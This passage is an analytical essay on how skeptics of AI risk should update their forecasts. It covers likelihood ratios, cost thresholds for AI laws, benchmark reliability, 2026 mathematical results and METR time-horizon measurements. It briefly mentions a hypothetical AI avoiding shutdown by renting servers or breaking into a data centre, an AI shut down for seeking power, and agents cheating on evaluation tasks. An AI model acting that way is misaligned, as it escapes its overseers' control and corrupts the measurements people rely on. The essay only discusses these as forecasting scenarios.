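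Rosenberg and colleagues expected the answer to close about 5% of the gap. They illustrated this with two participants they called Blake and Yael. Blake put the risk of catastrophe at 0.2% and would barely move either way. Yael started at 22.9% and would go to 30.5% if an evaluator reported these abilities by the end of 2030, and to 19.4% if none did. The gap between them would grow from 22.7 points to about 30 with such a report and shrink to about 19 without one. Since both thought the finding unlikely, the researchers calculated an expected gap of 21.5 points.

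Most of the expected agreement thus comes from the finding not appearing. If it did appear, the median doubter's estimate would rise from 0.1% to 1%, a likelihood ratio of about 10. But this person gave the finding only a 1% chance, so its absence would lower their estimate only to about 0.09%. The worried side thought the finding more likely, so their estimate would have to fall further as the years passed without it. Whether evaluators have now come close to reporting it depends on the evidence about long autonomous work.

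Participants also disagreed about what the finding would mean. One doubter pointed out that a model might have all three abilities only barely, and that the discovery would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. One worried participant would have become slightly less worried, because the finding would show that evaluators could catch such abilities in time. The wording also leaves open how capable the model would have to be. It might avoid shutdown by renting servers from several companies or by breaking into a guarded data centre, which is far harder. METR (2025) later worked with the institute on a pilot survey that asked 8 AI forecasting experts and 10 superforecasters what several hypothetical test results would imply for the pace of AI research. METR noted that people still disagree substantially about how to interpret such measurements.

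An observation can't settle much between people who interpret it in opposite ways. They would do better to agree before the test on what each result would mean, and to make the question narrow enough that each result has only one interpretation.

### Working backwards to a likelihood ratio

Most people find it hard to state a likelihood ratio, but it can be calculated from numbers that are easier to estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an imaginary skeptic who puts the risk at 1% and has found a question with a 20% chance of a yes. A yes would raise this person's estimate to 3.37%, and a no would lower it to 0.41%. These figures show roughly how informative a typical skeptic found their own best question, so they do not describe the autonomy crux.

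The numbers pass the averaging test, since 20% of 3.37 plus 80% of 0.41 is 1.0. The event raises the odds of catastrophe from 1:99 to about 3.5:97, so the likelihood ratio is about 3.5. This skeptic is implicitly claiming that the event has a 67% chance of happening if AI will cause a catastrophe, and a 20% chance otherwise. If those two figures look wrong to the skeptic, the 3.37% should look wrong too.

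A ratio of 3.5 is modest and would move an estimate of 0.1% to 0.35%. Yet it was about the highest any question reached, even though the participants spent eight weeks looking for the events that would change their minds the most.

### Which questions are worth asking

Value of information is how much learning the answer to a question is expected to improve a person's forecast of something else. If *U* is the catastrophe and *c* the event in question, the institute's formula is:

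value of information = P(*c*) × D(P(*U* if *c*), P(*U*)) + P(not *c*) × D(P(*U* if not *c*), P(*U*))

D measures the distance between an old probability *p* and a new one *q*. It equals *q* × log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) × log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)), which is the accuracy a forecaster would expect to lose by staying at *p* when the evidence supports *q*. A question's score is the sum of D over its possible answers, with each D multiplied by the probability of that answer. With natural logarithms, the imaginary skeptic's question scores about 0.0053. A question that revealed for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would score 0.056, so the skeptic's question scores about 9.5% of that.

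A dramatic event can have almost no value of information if nobody expects it. Suppose an AI system caused a disaster with at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion of damage, and another at least ten times as large followed within three years. The median doubter would have raised their estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%, but gave this sequence only about a 0.2% chance of happening. Rosenberg and colleagues call such events red flags. Value of information is the better guide for deciding which tests to fund this year, but red flags may be better for writing if-then commitments, because a commitment that is never triggered imposes little burden.

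Much of what makes the news scored close to zero. Neither the median doubter nor the median worried participant would have learned anything from American economic growth above 4% a year, AI systems writing review articles and hit apps by themselves, or a federal requirement to test models before release. The median doubter gave a 70% chance that AI could reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code by 2030, and estimated the risk at 0.12% whether or not that happened. Participants spent only about ten minutes on most of these forecasts, and some may have disliked the exact wording. Even so, the coding answer is consistent, because a person who expects a capability and doesn't think it bears on catastrophe has no reason to change their estimate when it arrives.

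For each side, the most valuable question resolving by 2030 was whether people like them would change their minds. The doubters' question was whether the median superforecaster would come to see at least a 5% risk of extinction, and the worried participants' was whether three of five named safety researchers would halve their estimates. Deferring to trusted peers is reasonable if they know something you don't. But if a colleague changes their mind because of a test result you have also read, counting both the result and their reaction uses the same evidence twice.

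One worried participant at 30% would have fallen to 15% if the researchers halved their estimates, and gave that a 20% chance of happening. By conservation of expected evidence, that participant was committed to rising to almost 34% if the researchers' estimates stayed the same. The median doubter would not have moved in either case, so the question would have driven the two sides further apart on average.

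The institute also ran a project to find better questions. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about what might happen on the way to an AI catastrophe, turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions, and had eight superforecasters rate them. Most of these superforecasters had already taken part in the 2023 debates. The eight raters put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 0.25% on average.

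Concrete harm would raise their estimates of extinction risk most. If AI systems killed more than a million people by 2050 without any human intending it, and experts judged that the world's response had not reduced the danger, their estimates would rise 23-fold on average. They gave this scenario a 6% chance. The next largest rise, 13-fold, would follow if AI systems shut many people out of their bank accounts, elections or the internet by 2030. They gave human-level machine intelligence by 2040 a 53% chance, but its arrival would not change their average estimate.

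These averages are fragile. The 13-fold figure depends almost entirely on one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance and would have raised their forecast from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The average change among the others was zero. None of the differences between questions was statistically significant. The preference for concrete harm is more believable because the earlier study found it too, although many of the same people took part in both. McCaslin and colleagues also surveyed 11 worried experts, who gave much more weight to whether developers had aligned powerful AI, and ranked human-level machine intelligence third of the 13 questions they saw.

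The superforecasters then considered four warning signs together: AI-caused mass deaths with a weak response, people locked out of normal life, cheap pathogens that could cause extinction, and an expensive AI system that its developers shut down because it was seeking power. If all four happened, their estimate would rise about 11-fold. Multiplying the four separate effects would have given a rise of more than 1,000-fold. Part of the difference comes from the one outlier and the method of averaging, but the other warning signs would also be much less surprising if AI had already killed a million people. If none of the four appeared, the superforecasters' estimate would fall by about 70%. A skeptic could reasonably lower their own estimate by that much in 2050, as long as they had been willing to accept the 11-fold rise.

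### From faster progress to higher risk

Few capability observations resemble the events on these lists. Most are evidence about how fast AI is progressing, and a skeptic has to work out how much a change in their view of that speed should change their view of the danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports forecasts that help with this. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, the institute asked its panel of AI experts for the probability that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the people alive within five years. The experts answered for two scenarios. In the slow-progress scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid-progress scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

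| Median expert's risk of an AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Suppose someone adopts the figures for 2100, a 10% risk of catastrophe if progress is rapid and 2% if it is slow, and ignores the possibilities in between. If they think there is a 20% chance of rapid progress, their overall estimate of the risk is 20% of 10 plus 80% of 2, or 3.6%. If a run of striking results then persuades them that the chance is 60%, their estimate rises to 6.8%. The results had a likelihood ratio of six on the speed of progress, but the estimated risk of catastrophe less than doubled.

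Another skeptic might also see a 20% chance of rapid progress and accept that it would make the risk five times as high, but put the overall risk at 0.1%. If this person became certain that progress will be rapid, their estimate would rise only to about 0.28%. To raise it further, they would need evidence that AI is more dangerous at a given level of ability than they had thought.

The multiplier is different for other harms. The median expert expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to be $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, about 1.5 times as much.

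The panel's forecasts also suggest that the date of an accident can matter more than the fact that it happened. The median superforecaster put a 70% chance on AI causing a single event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage by 2050. Someone who holds that view can raise their estimate of a global catastrophe by a factor of at most 1.4 when such an event happens, because they already expected it. An early accident would be more surprising. The same group put the chance of the event coming by 2031 at one in four if it happened at all, or about 18% overall. An accident by then could therefore raise the estimate by a factor of up to almost six.

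All of these figures are group medians, so no single person need hold them all. In the 2023 study, the median forecast among worried participants was 25% at the start, 25% if evaluators reported the autonomous abilities, and 22.78% if they did not. Nobody who doubted that the finding would come could consistently hold all three numbers, because a weighted average of 25 and 22.78 is less than 25. Each participant's own forecasts were consistent, but the median participant differed from question to question.

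For the same reason, the fivefold increase is a comparison between two medians, and individual experts may expect a much larger or smaller effect. In a tournament the institute ran in 2022, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100. The smaller figures from 2026 come from a different group answering a conditional question, so they aren't evidence that experts have become less worried. In 2025 the institute initially reported that experts saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, when it had asked what share of the panel would later describe progress as rapid. It corrected the wording after readers complained. A skeptic can use the structure of these forecasts but should put in their own numbers.

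### When a changed estimate justifies a rule

Let *p* be the probability of the catastrophe, *r* the share of that risk the rule would remove, *L* the loss if the catastrophe happens, and *C* the total cost of the rule. The rule is worth having when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

or equivalently when *p* is greater than *C* / (*r* × *L*). Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output. A licensing law would cost $50 billion over its lifetime and remove a tenth of the risk. The threshold is then 0.5%. A skeptic at 0.1% would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 5 to support the law.

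If the law removes only a twentieth of the risk, the threshold doubles and so, very nearly, does the ratio.

| Share of the risk the law removes | Threshold for *p* | Ratio needed by someone at 0.1% | Ratio needed by someone at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.5% | 5 | None, already above |
| 5% | 1% | 10 | None, at the threshold |
| 1% | 5% | 53 | 5 |
| 0% | None | No ratio is enough | No ratio is enough |

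The autonomy finding has a ratio of about 10 for the median doubter, which would be enough to justify a law that removed a tenth of the risk and barely enough for one that removed a twentieth. A finding with a ratio of 3.5 would not be enough for either law, though two independent findings of that strength would have a combined ratio of about 12. No finding about capabilities could justify a law that removed none of the risk, for example because dangerous users switched to a foreign model, which is why Castro's position on Mythos is consistent.

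By the same formula, a reporting duty that costs $500 million and removes 1% of the risk has a threshold of 0.05%, so the skeptic who puts the risk at 0.1% should already support it.

A supporter of licensing who starts at 25% is equally hard to move in the other direction. To bring this person below the 0.5% threshold, an observation would have to be about 66 times more probable if no catastrophe is coming than if one is. The median worried participant in 2023 would have ended at 22.78% without the autonomy finding. Even a theoretical solution to alignment that most careful researchers accepted would have left them at 2%, still four times the threshold. Evidence that the law fails to reduce the risk, or costs far more than expected, should move such a person much more than any disappointing model.

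Forecasters can estimate both *r* and *p*, though they have estimated *r* less often. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic under different assumptions about AI abilities and safeguards. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* surveyed 272 experts, who judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had at least a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes within five years. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), five of them, including weapons and cyberattacks, were still above 10% with pragmatic safeguards. This count is only a crude guide to *r*, because a risk that fell from 40% to 12% would stay on the list while one that fell from 11% to 9% would leave it. Most of the evidence about *r*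 will have to come from enforcement.

The formula has another weakness that surveys can't fix. It treats a tiny chance of an enormous loss as equal to a certain small loss, so anyone who makes *L* large enough can justify almost any law. Kapoor and Narayanan refuse to use such probabilities partly to guard against this. But the formula is still useful without exact numbers, because two people can fill it in with rough guesses and find out whether they disagree about *p*, *r*, *L* or *C*. Benchmark results bear mainly on *p*.

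### Lock-in and the value of waiting

Ball's worry about early laws adds another cost. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the licensing law is badly designed and Congress cannot repeal it, at a further cost of $100 billion. The expected cost of lock-in is then $50 billion, which doubles the total cost and raises the threshold from 0.5% to 1%. The skeptic at 0.1% now needs a ratio of 10, the same as if the law worked half as well.

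Waiting can also be valuable because more evidence may arrive. For the imaginary skeptic at 1%, the answer to their best question has a 20% chance of raising their estimate to 3.37% and an 80% chance of lowering it to 0.41%. If we leave lock-in aside and assume the original law, which costs $50 billion and removes a tenth of the risk of a $100 trillion loss, each percentage point of risk makes the law worth $100 billion. At the skeptic's current 1%, passing it now has a net benefit of $50 billion.

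If the government waits for the answer, there is a 20% chance that the law will be worth $337 billion, for a net benefit of $287 billion. In the other 80% of cases the law would be worth only $41 billion, less than its $50 billion cost, so the government doesn't pass it. The average benefit of waiting is therefore about $57 billion, slightly more than the benefit of acting at once. So a person can believe that a law is worth its cost today and still sensibly prefer to wait.

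In this example, waiting loses its $7 billion advantage and becomes the worse choice if more than about 11% of the risk falls before the answer arrives. The panel's medians imply that about 4% of the risk between now and 2100 falls before the end of 2030 if progress is slow, and 10% if it is rapid. On those figures, waiting until 2030 is narrowly better in both cases. But as Wiblin argued to Ball, a legislature would then still have to write the law, and officials would have to build the means of enforcing it. Even a few more years of delay could make waiting the worse choice.

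New information has no such value for the skeptic at 0.1%. A ratio of 3.5 would raise their estimate only to 0.35%, which is below the threshold, so they would oppose the law whatever the answer was. They may still want to know the answer, but they have no reason to wait for it before deciding.

The case for waiting also depends on the law being hard to undo. If legislators include an expiry date, they can pass the law now, keep its protection while the evidence comes in, and let it lapse if the alarming result does not appear. The law would still impose a few years of compliance costs. A skeptic who mainly objects to lock-in should find an expiring law much easier to accept than a permanent one, provided they believe legislators would let it expire.

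## Do benchmark jumps show that skeptics misjudged the pace?

Most of the new evidence a legislature receives while it waits for better evidence is test scores. Some skeptics predict that AI progress will soon stall, and test scores can contradict that forecast. Others argue that companies adopt new tools slowly or that governments write rules badly. A jump in scores should change a skeptic's mind only if the measurement is sound and bears on something that skeptic believes.

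### What a score measures

A benchmark score samples a wider ability and holds only for stated conditions, such as a limit on attempts, tools and computing time. Equal gains in percentage points also don't necessarily reflect equal gains in ability. If a model starts at 5% and its odds of solving a typical task triple every year, its next five yearly scores will be about 14%, 32%, 59%, 81% and 93%. The yearly gain rises to 27 points and then falls to 12, even though the odds grow at a constant rate. A 27-point jump is therefore compatible with a forecast of steady progress.

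Epoch AI, a research group, gets around this by combining many tests into one Capabilities Index. It found that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two, with growth speeding up in April 2024. Around then, companies turned to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. One of these models later helped change Ball's position. A speedup like this is stronger evidence than a high score, because a skeptic who expects steady growth already expects high scores.

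An acceleration is stronger evidence that skeptics misjudged the pace if it carries over to unfamiliar tasks. Epoch AI looked for an acceleration in four measures and found it in three. The exception was an index from WeirdML V2, a test in which models get five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Epoch suggests that companies may not have aimed their recent training at such restricted conditions. If so, part of the acceleration is specific to the kinds of task that companies chose to train on.

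### How a jump can mislead

The best-documented recent case is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source software projects. A model solves a problem if its change to the code passes the project's automated tests. In March 2026, METR reported in its *Notes* that maintainers of such projects would reject roughly half of the passing changes written by recent AI agents. At that rate, a model that scores 80% produces acceptable work on about 40% of the tasks.

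The agents could not revise their work after feedback, as human contributors can, so 40% is probably too low. The finding also casts more doubt on the level of the score than on its trend. If maintainers reject half the passing work of old and new models alike, a rise from 20% to 80% is still a fourfold improvement, from 10% to 40%. The jump is misleading only if the passing work on newly solved tasks is worse than on the old ones.

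Leaked questions can distort the trend too. Public tests end up in the text that later models learn from, so a model can score well from memory. METR (2026) met a version of this problem in a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. An agent's winning idea might come straight from published research, and nobody sees the ideas that failed. Tuning to the test is harder to detect. The company trains a model on thousands of similar questions rather than the test's own, and the model improves at that format more than at anything else.

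Repeated attempts can also produce a record by luck. ForecastBench compares AI forecasts with those that superforecasters made in 2024. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, collected their objections in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*: several AI systems enter every two weeks, the human baseline never changes, and many questions concern weather, sport or share prices, where access to data matters more than judgment. If 20 systems each had an independent 5% chance of beating the baseline by luck, there would be a 64% chance that at least one did. On questions drawn from prediction markets, which depend more on judgment, the superforecasters' error was 0.40 when Good Judgment wrote, against 0.59 for the nearest AI.

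A company can also raise its score by spending more on computing time for each question. Comparing how fast the cost of a task doubles with how fast the measured ability doubles is a way to check for this. Redwood Research's *Most recent progress probably isn't from unsustainable inference scaling* concludes that most recent progress probably doesn't depend on increases in this spending that can't continue. An ability that requires more computing time is still real, but for a skeptic thinking about criminals, it also matters whether a criminal could afford it.

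Saturation has the opposite effect, because a test can hide a jump once models answer nearly everything correctly. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that this was a practical difficulty for METR's staff by November 2026. So flat scores on an old test are poor evidence that AI has stalled.

### Problems that nobody had solved

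Open problems in mathematics are an unusually clean test of AI because a model can't have memorised an answer that nobody had found. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Its proof shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen. If Buckmaster is right, the test was less clean than it seemed, because OpenAI got the idea for the method, though not the answer, from someone else's work.

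In November Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the harder version, in which no outside force pushes the fluid. On 20 November Alpöge also released a proof, found with Anthropic's Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge's attempts to get a readable version from Claude ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, so Alpöge published only the 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

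Outsiders checked the proof within a day, and few benchmark results have been checked as closely. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) confirmed that the code compiles, that it proves exactly the standard statement of the hypothesis, and that several independent proof checkers accept it. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, separately checked all 175,187 files and found no errors.

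These two results involved huge computing budgets or a lot of expert steering. OpenAI's 6 October release of papers on 372 open problems is better evidence of what a model does routinely. Almost all of the papers came from a simple prompt, and Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the average at about three hours of ordinary computing per result. OpenAI had posed some 4,000 problems, so the success rate was about 9%. It claimed complete solutions for 63% of the 372 and supplied complete Lean proofs for 42%. By 10 October it had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others.

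*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open math problems by how often papers mention them and counts 32 of the top 100 as resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. The most in any earlier year was four. Humans solved some of the 32 with heavy AI help. The AI results were not mostly counterexamples, which need search more than insight. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of the AI results and a quarter of the human results of the past decade.

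Experts had not expected the October results. The mathematician Tim Santens had considered one of them "complete science fiction", according to Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). Roman Sauer recognised a favourite trick of their own in the solutions to two very different problems. The models had learned the trick from people but applied it to problems on which people had not used it.

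Mathematics is still a favourable case for AI. A computer can check a proof, so a company can train a model on millions of attempts and discard the failures at no risk. Few jobs allow this kind of training. Even within mathematics, Quanta found that AI is currently limited in the search for elliptic curves of unusually high rank.

### A break in OpenAI's training record

Different evidence about pace comes from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text before developers train it for particular tasks. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the *i*-th word fragment that actually comes next, its loss is

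loss = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p₁* + ln *p₂* + … + ln *p_N*)

and a lower figure means better prediction. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist published the losses of its models back to GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of the company's own code (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*).

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to the 13 models' losses. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. The typical probability that a model gave to the correct next fragment therefore grew by about 2% a year before the change and about 17% a year after it. This measurement avoids several faults of ordinary benchmarks because it uses code held out of training and allows no retries.

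The same data support some skeptics' view of the earlier period. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, nearly three years apart. People who said in 2024 that pretraining had stopped producing gains were roughly right about OpenAI, but wrong if they concluded that AI had stopped improving. The gains were coming from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which developers reward a model for good answers. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on capability.

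It is much less clear what the break means for the future. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests the mundane explanation that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of saved-up research and unused computing power. If this catch-up explains the steep line, it should flatten in 2027, whereas it should stay steep or get steeper if AI's own contribution to research is driving it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist similarly argues that OpenAI's and Anthropic's test-score gains each sped up about twofold, but only once and at different times, which looks more like two companies adopting one method than a self-reinforcing process.

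The steep segment of the curve also covers less than a year, the set of code is small, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. Broader capability indexes show no matching break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers hypothesised on 5 December that this mismatch may arise because models differ in how well they use extra output. The loss record is therefore strong evidence against the claim that pretraining is exhausted, but weak evidence that progress will keep accelerating.

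### From a score to a policy

Suppose a skeptic is 60% confident in each of three claims: that AI will stall, that its effects will come slowly, and that rules written now will backfire. The table uses rough guesses of how likely the mathematical results of 2026 were as of the start of that year.

| Claim | Chance of the results if it is true | Chance if it is false | Confidence afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
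| AI will stall | 2% | 20% | 13% |
| Effects will be slow | 18% | 22% | 55% |
| Rules will backfire | 20% | 20% | 60% |

Readers can substitute their own guesses, but it is hard to find defensible ones that change the pattern. Anyone who opposed rules because they expected AI progress to stall soon misjudged the pace and should now look for another reason. The 372 October results shouldn't be counted as 372 independent pieces of evidence, since most came from one model using one procedure. They should change confidence in the second claim a little, because AI must have an ability before that ability can have effects. They should not change confidence in the third, because proving theorems has nothing to do with how agencies behave.

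Scores can also be used in policy to trigger commitments. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on limits, based partly on loss, and not cross them until they can better understand and monitor their models. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed shared measures and published Anthropic's own curve, but pointed out that loss leaves out reinforcement learning. Companies tune to thresholds as they do to tests, so a limit on pretraining alone would give them a reason to push harder on reinforcement learning.

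### Ability without much economic effect yet

People who expect slow effects have a good reply, which is that AI has barely affected the economy so far. Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated in November that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. Those gains come from spending on AI, and Furman called the signs that workers produce more because of AI "debatable and not large". The October mathematics results have not changed this either. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, knew of no direct practical use for any of them, though he expects that some would follow once people understood the ideas.

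Even inside AI companies, where few obstacles to adoption remain, the gains are smaller when the measure is closer to useful work. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview led its staff to merge eight times as much code. Staff estimated that their own productivity rose about fourfold, and a separate METR survey found a gain of about twofold. METR (2026) urges caution with all of these figures, since more code is not the same as more research.

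The most capable models are only months old, so we would expect small productivity gains in 2026 whether AI's effects are going to take five years or thirty. Low productivity growth is therefore weak evidence that the effects will be slow, much as AI proofs of theorems are weak evidence that they won't be. Some causes of delay may also be temporary. Factories were slow to switch to electric power, and Rinehart (2026) told a Senate committee that looser regulation after 1914–17 helped by allowing experiments with new production methods.

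### The benchmark result that would still be informative

Another record on an existing test would change few minds, because almost everyone now expects one. A more useful test would cover ordinary work that AI companies have not trained their models to do and that can't be graded automatically. It could be modeled on METR's review of code changes. Researchers would choose projects that began after the model's training ended, in software and a few other fields such as accounting or legal work, and set the model's budget below the cost of a human contributor. The people responsible for each project would then accept or reject work from both humans and the model, without knowing which had produced it. The human work is needed for comparison, because maintainers reject some of that too.

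Suppose the reviewers accepted the model's work as often as that of established contributors. Much of the case for slow effects depends on AI fitting badly into organisations whose know-how nobody has written down, so this result might be four times as probable if that case is wrong as if it is right. A skeptic who was 60% confident in slow effects would drop to about 27%. If reviewers kept rejecting half of the work while scores on automated tests rose, the same skeptic would have reason to be somewhat more confident.

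## Can AI systems work for long periods on their own?

Reviewers who accept or reject finished work can't tell how much help the model needed along the way, which matters for several skeptical premises. An agent (an AI system that takes a series of actions toward a goal) that needed no supervision could speed up the slow reorganisation of work on which Narayanan and Kapoor base their economic forecast. They also expect people to stay in charge, but it is harder to check everything an agent produces in a week than the work of an assistant that stops every five minutes. Misuse depends on autonomy too, since a model that gets stuck at the twentieth step of an attack is little use to a criminal who lacks the skill to fix the problem.

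These premises require different levels of reliability. An employer wants an agent that almost always succeeds, because finding and repairing failed work costs money. An attacker who can easily retry can use a much less reliable one. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 succeeds is about 99%. The length of task that a model completes one time in five may therefore matter more for crime, while the length it completes nine times in ten may matter more for jobs.

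### How METR measures the length of a task

The usual measure of autonomy is the time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a stated success rate, with length measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the calculation.

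1. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, a kind of average that one very slow attempt distorts less than usual.

2. An AI agent attempts each task six times, and a program marks the results. Staff then look for runs in which the agent cheated.

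3. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the agent's results. If *p* is the probability of success and *t* is the task's length in hours, the curve is

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* × log₂ *t*

where *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit that agent's record.

4. METR reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the length at which it crosses 80%.

Suppose *a* is 2 and *b* is 0.6. At 50% the left side is zero, so log₂ *t* is 3.33 and the horizon is about 10 hours. At 80% the left side is ln 4, or 1.39, so log₂ *t* is 1.02 and the horizon is about 2 hours. The same model can therefore seem able to do 10 hours of work or only 2, depending on which figure appears in a headline.

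A 10-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a newcomer 10 hours, because the people METR times know as little about a project as a new hire would. Agents typically finish several times faster than people. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average, and the rate on a single task can be much higher or lower. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but on tasks of about that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying will therefore help an attacker less than it would if attempts were independent.

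### The trend and its error bars

| Model | Date of estimate | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2025 | About 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra and similar models | November 2026 | About a work week |

Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks in January, the long-run figure hardly changed, but the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 fell from 165 days to about 131. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, gives the newest estimate as 3.6 months.

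The horizons are much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. The interval is so wide because the model completed most of METR's tasks, and few long ones were left to test it on. The January set had 31 tasks that would take a person at least eight hours, but people had been timed on only five of them, and METR estimated the rest. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May, it warned that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Mythos Preview's reported 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes is well below that limit. The longer tasks that Kinniment and colleagues added in November raise the limit, but their human times are mostly estimates too.

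Two outsiders have reanalyzed METR's data. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that uncertainty about the human times could make every horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. If the horizon doubles every four months, that error puts the trend about five months ahead or behind, which is too little to justify a forecast that AI will need decades. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a flaw that matters more for extrapolation. For AI, tasks that take people 2 minutes are hardly easier than tasks that take them 30, so raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The early part of the curve therefore exaggerates how fast models were improving, while the recent part, if anything, understates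 it by comparison.

### Clean tasks and real work

The bigger doubt is whether time horizons on METR's tasks apply to ordinary work. The tasks come mainly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, give full instructions, and have answers that a program can check. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar growth in time horizons in other fields, but from very different starting points. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, no model in METR's original paper completed more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks.

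For its November update, METR tested models on work that can't be graded automatically. It asked them to design new tests of AI that its staff could use, and the staff judged none of the results useful. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", though every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised by the result, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

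The companies' own records are more informative because they cover thousands of ordinary working days. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its agents finished 46% of the research tasks staff gave them that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied widely by type of task. The agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a trained model (Udinmwen, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, 2026). OpenAI's staff also changed what they delegated between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from better choices about which tasks to delegate.

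*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses these records and Google's to calculate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. Part of the gap may come from differences in the tasks. METR picks tasks that people can do, while employees sometimes delegate something impossible or explain it badly. If a fifth of the delegated tasks could not be completed as given, even a perfect agent would succeed at most 80% of the time, and its measured 80% horizon would be close to zero. Naam's ratios are therefore better evidence that METR's chart overstates agents' reliability at work than of how much it overstates it.

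All this supports Narayanan and Kapoor on the economy, but it is less reassuring about misuse. An intruder knows at once whether a break-in has worked, so hacking resembles METR's well-defined tasks much more than it resembles running an office. A skeptic who heavily discounts time horizons when forecasting effects on jobs should therefore discount them much less for cyberattacks.

### Developers against the clock

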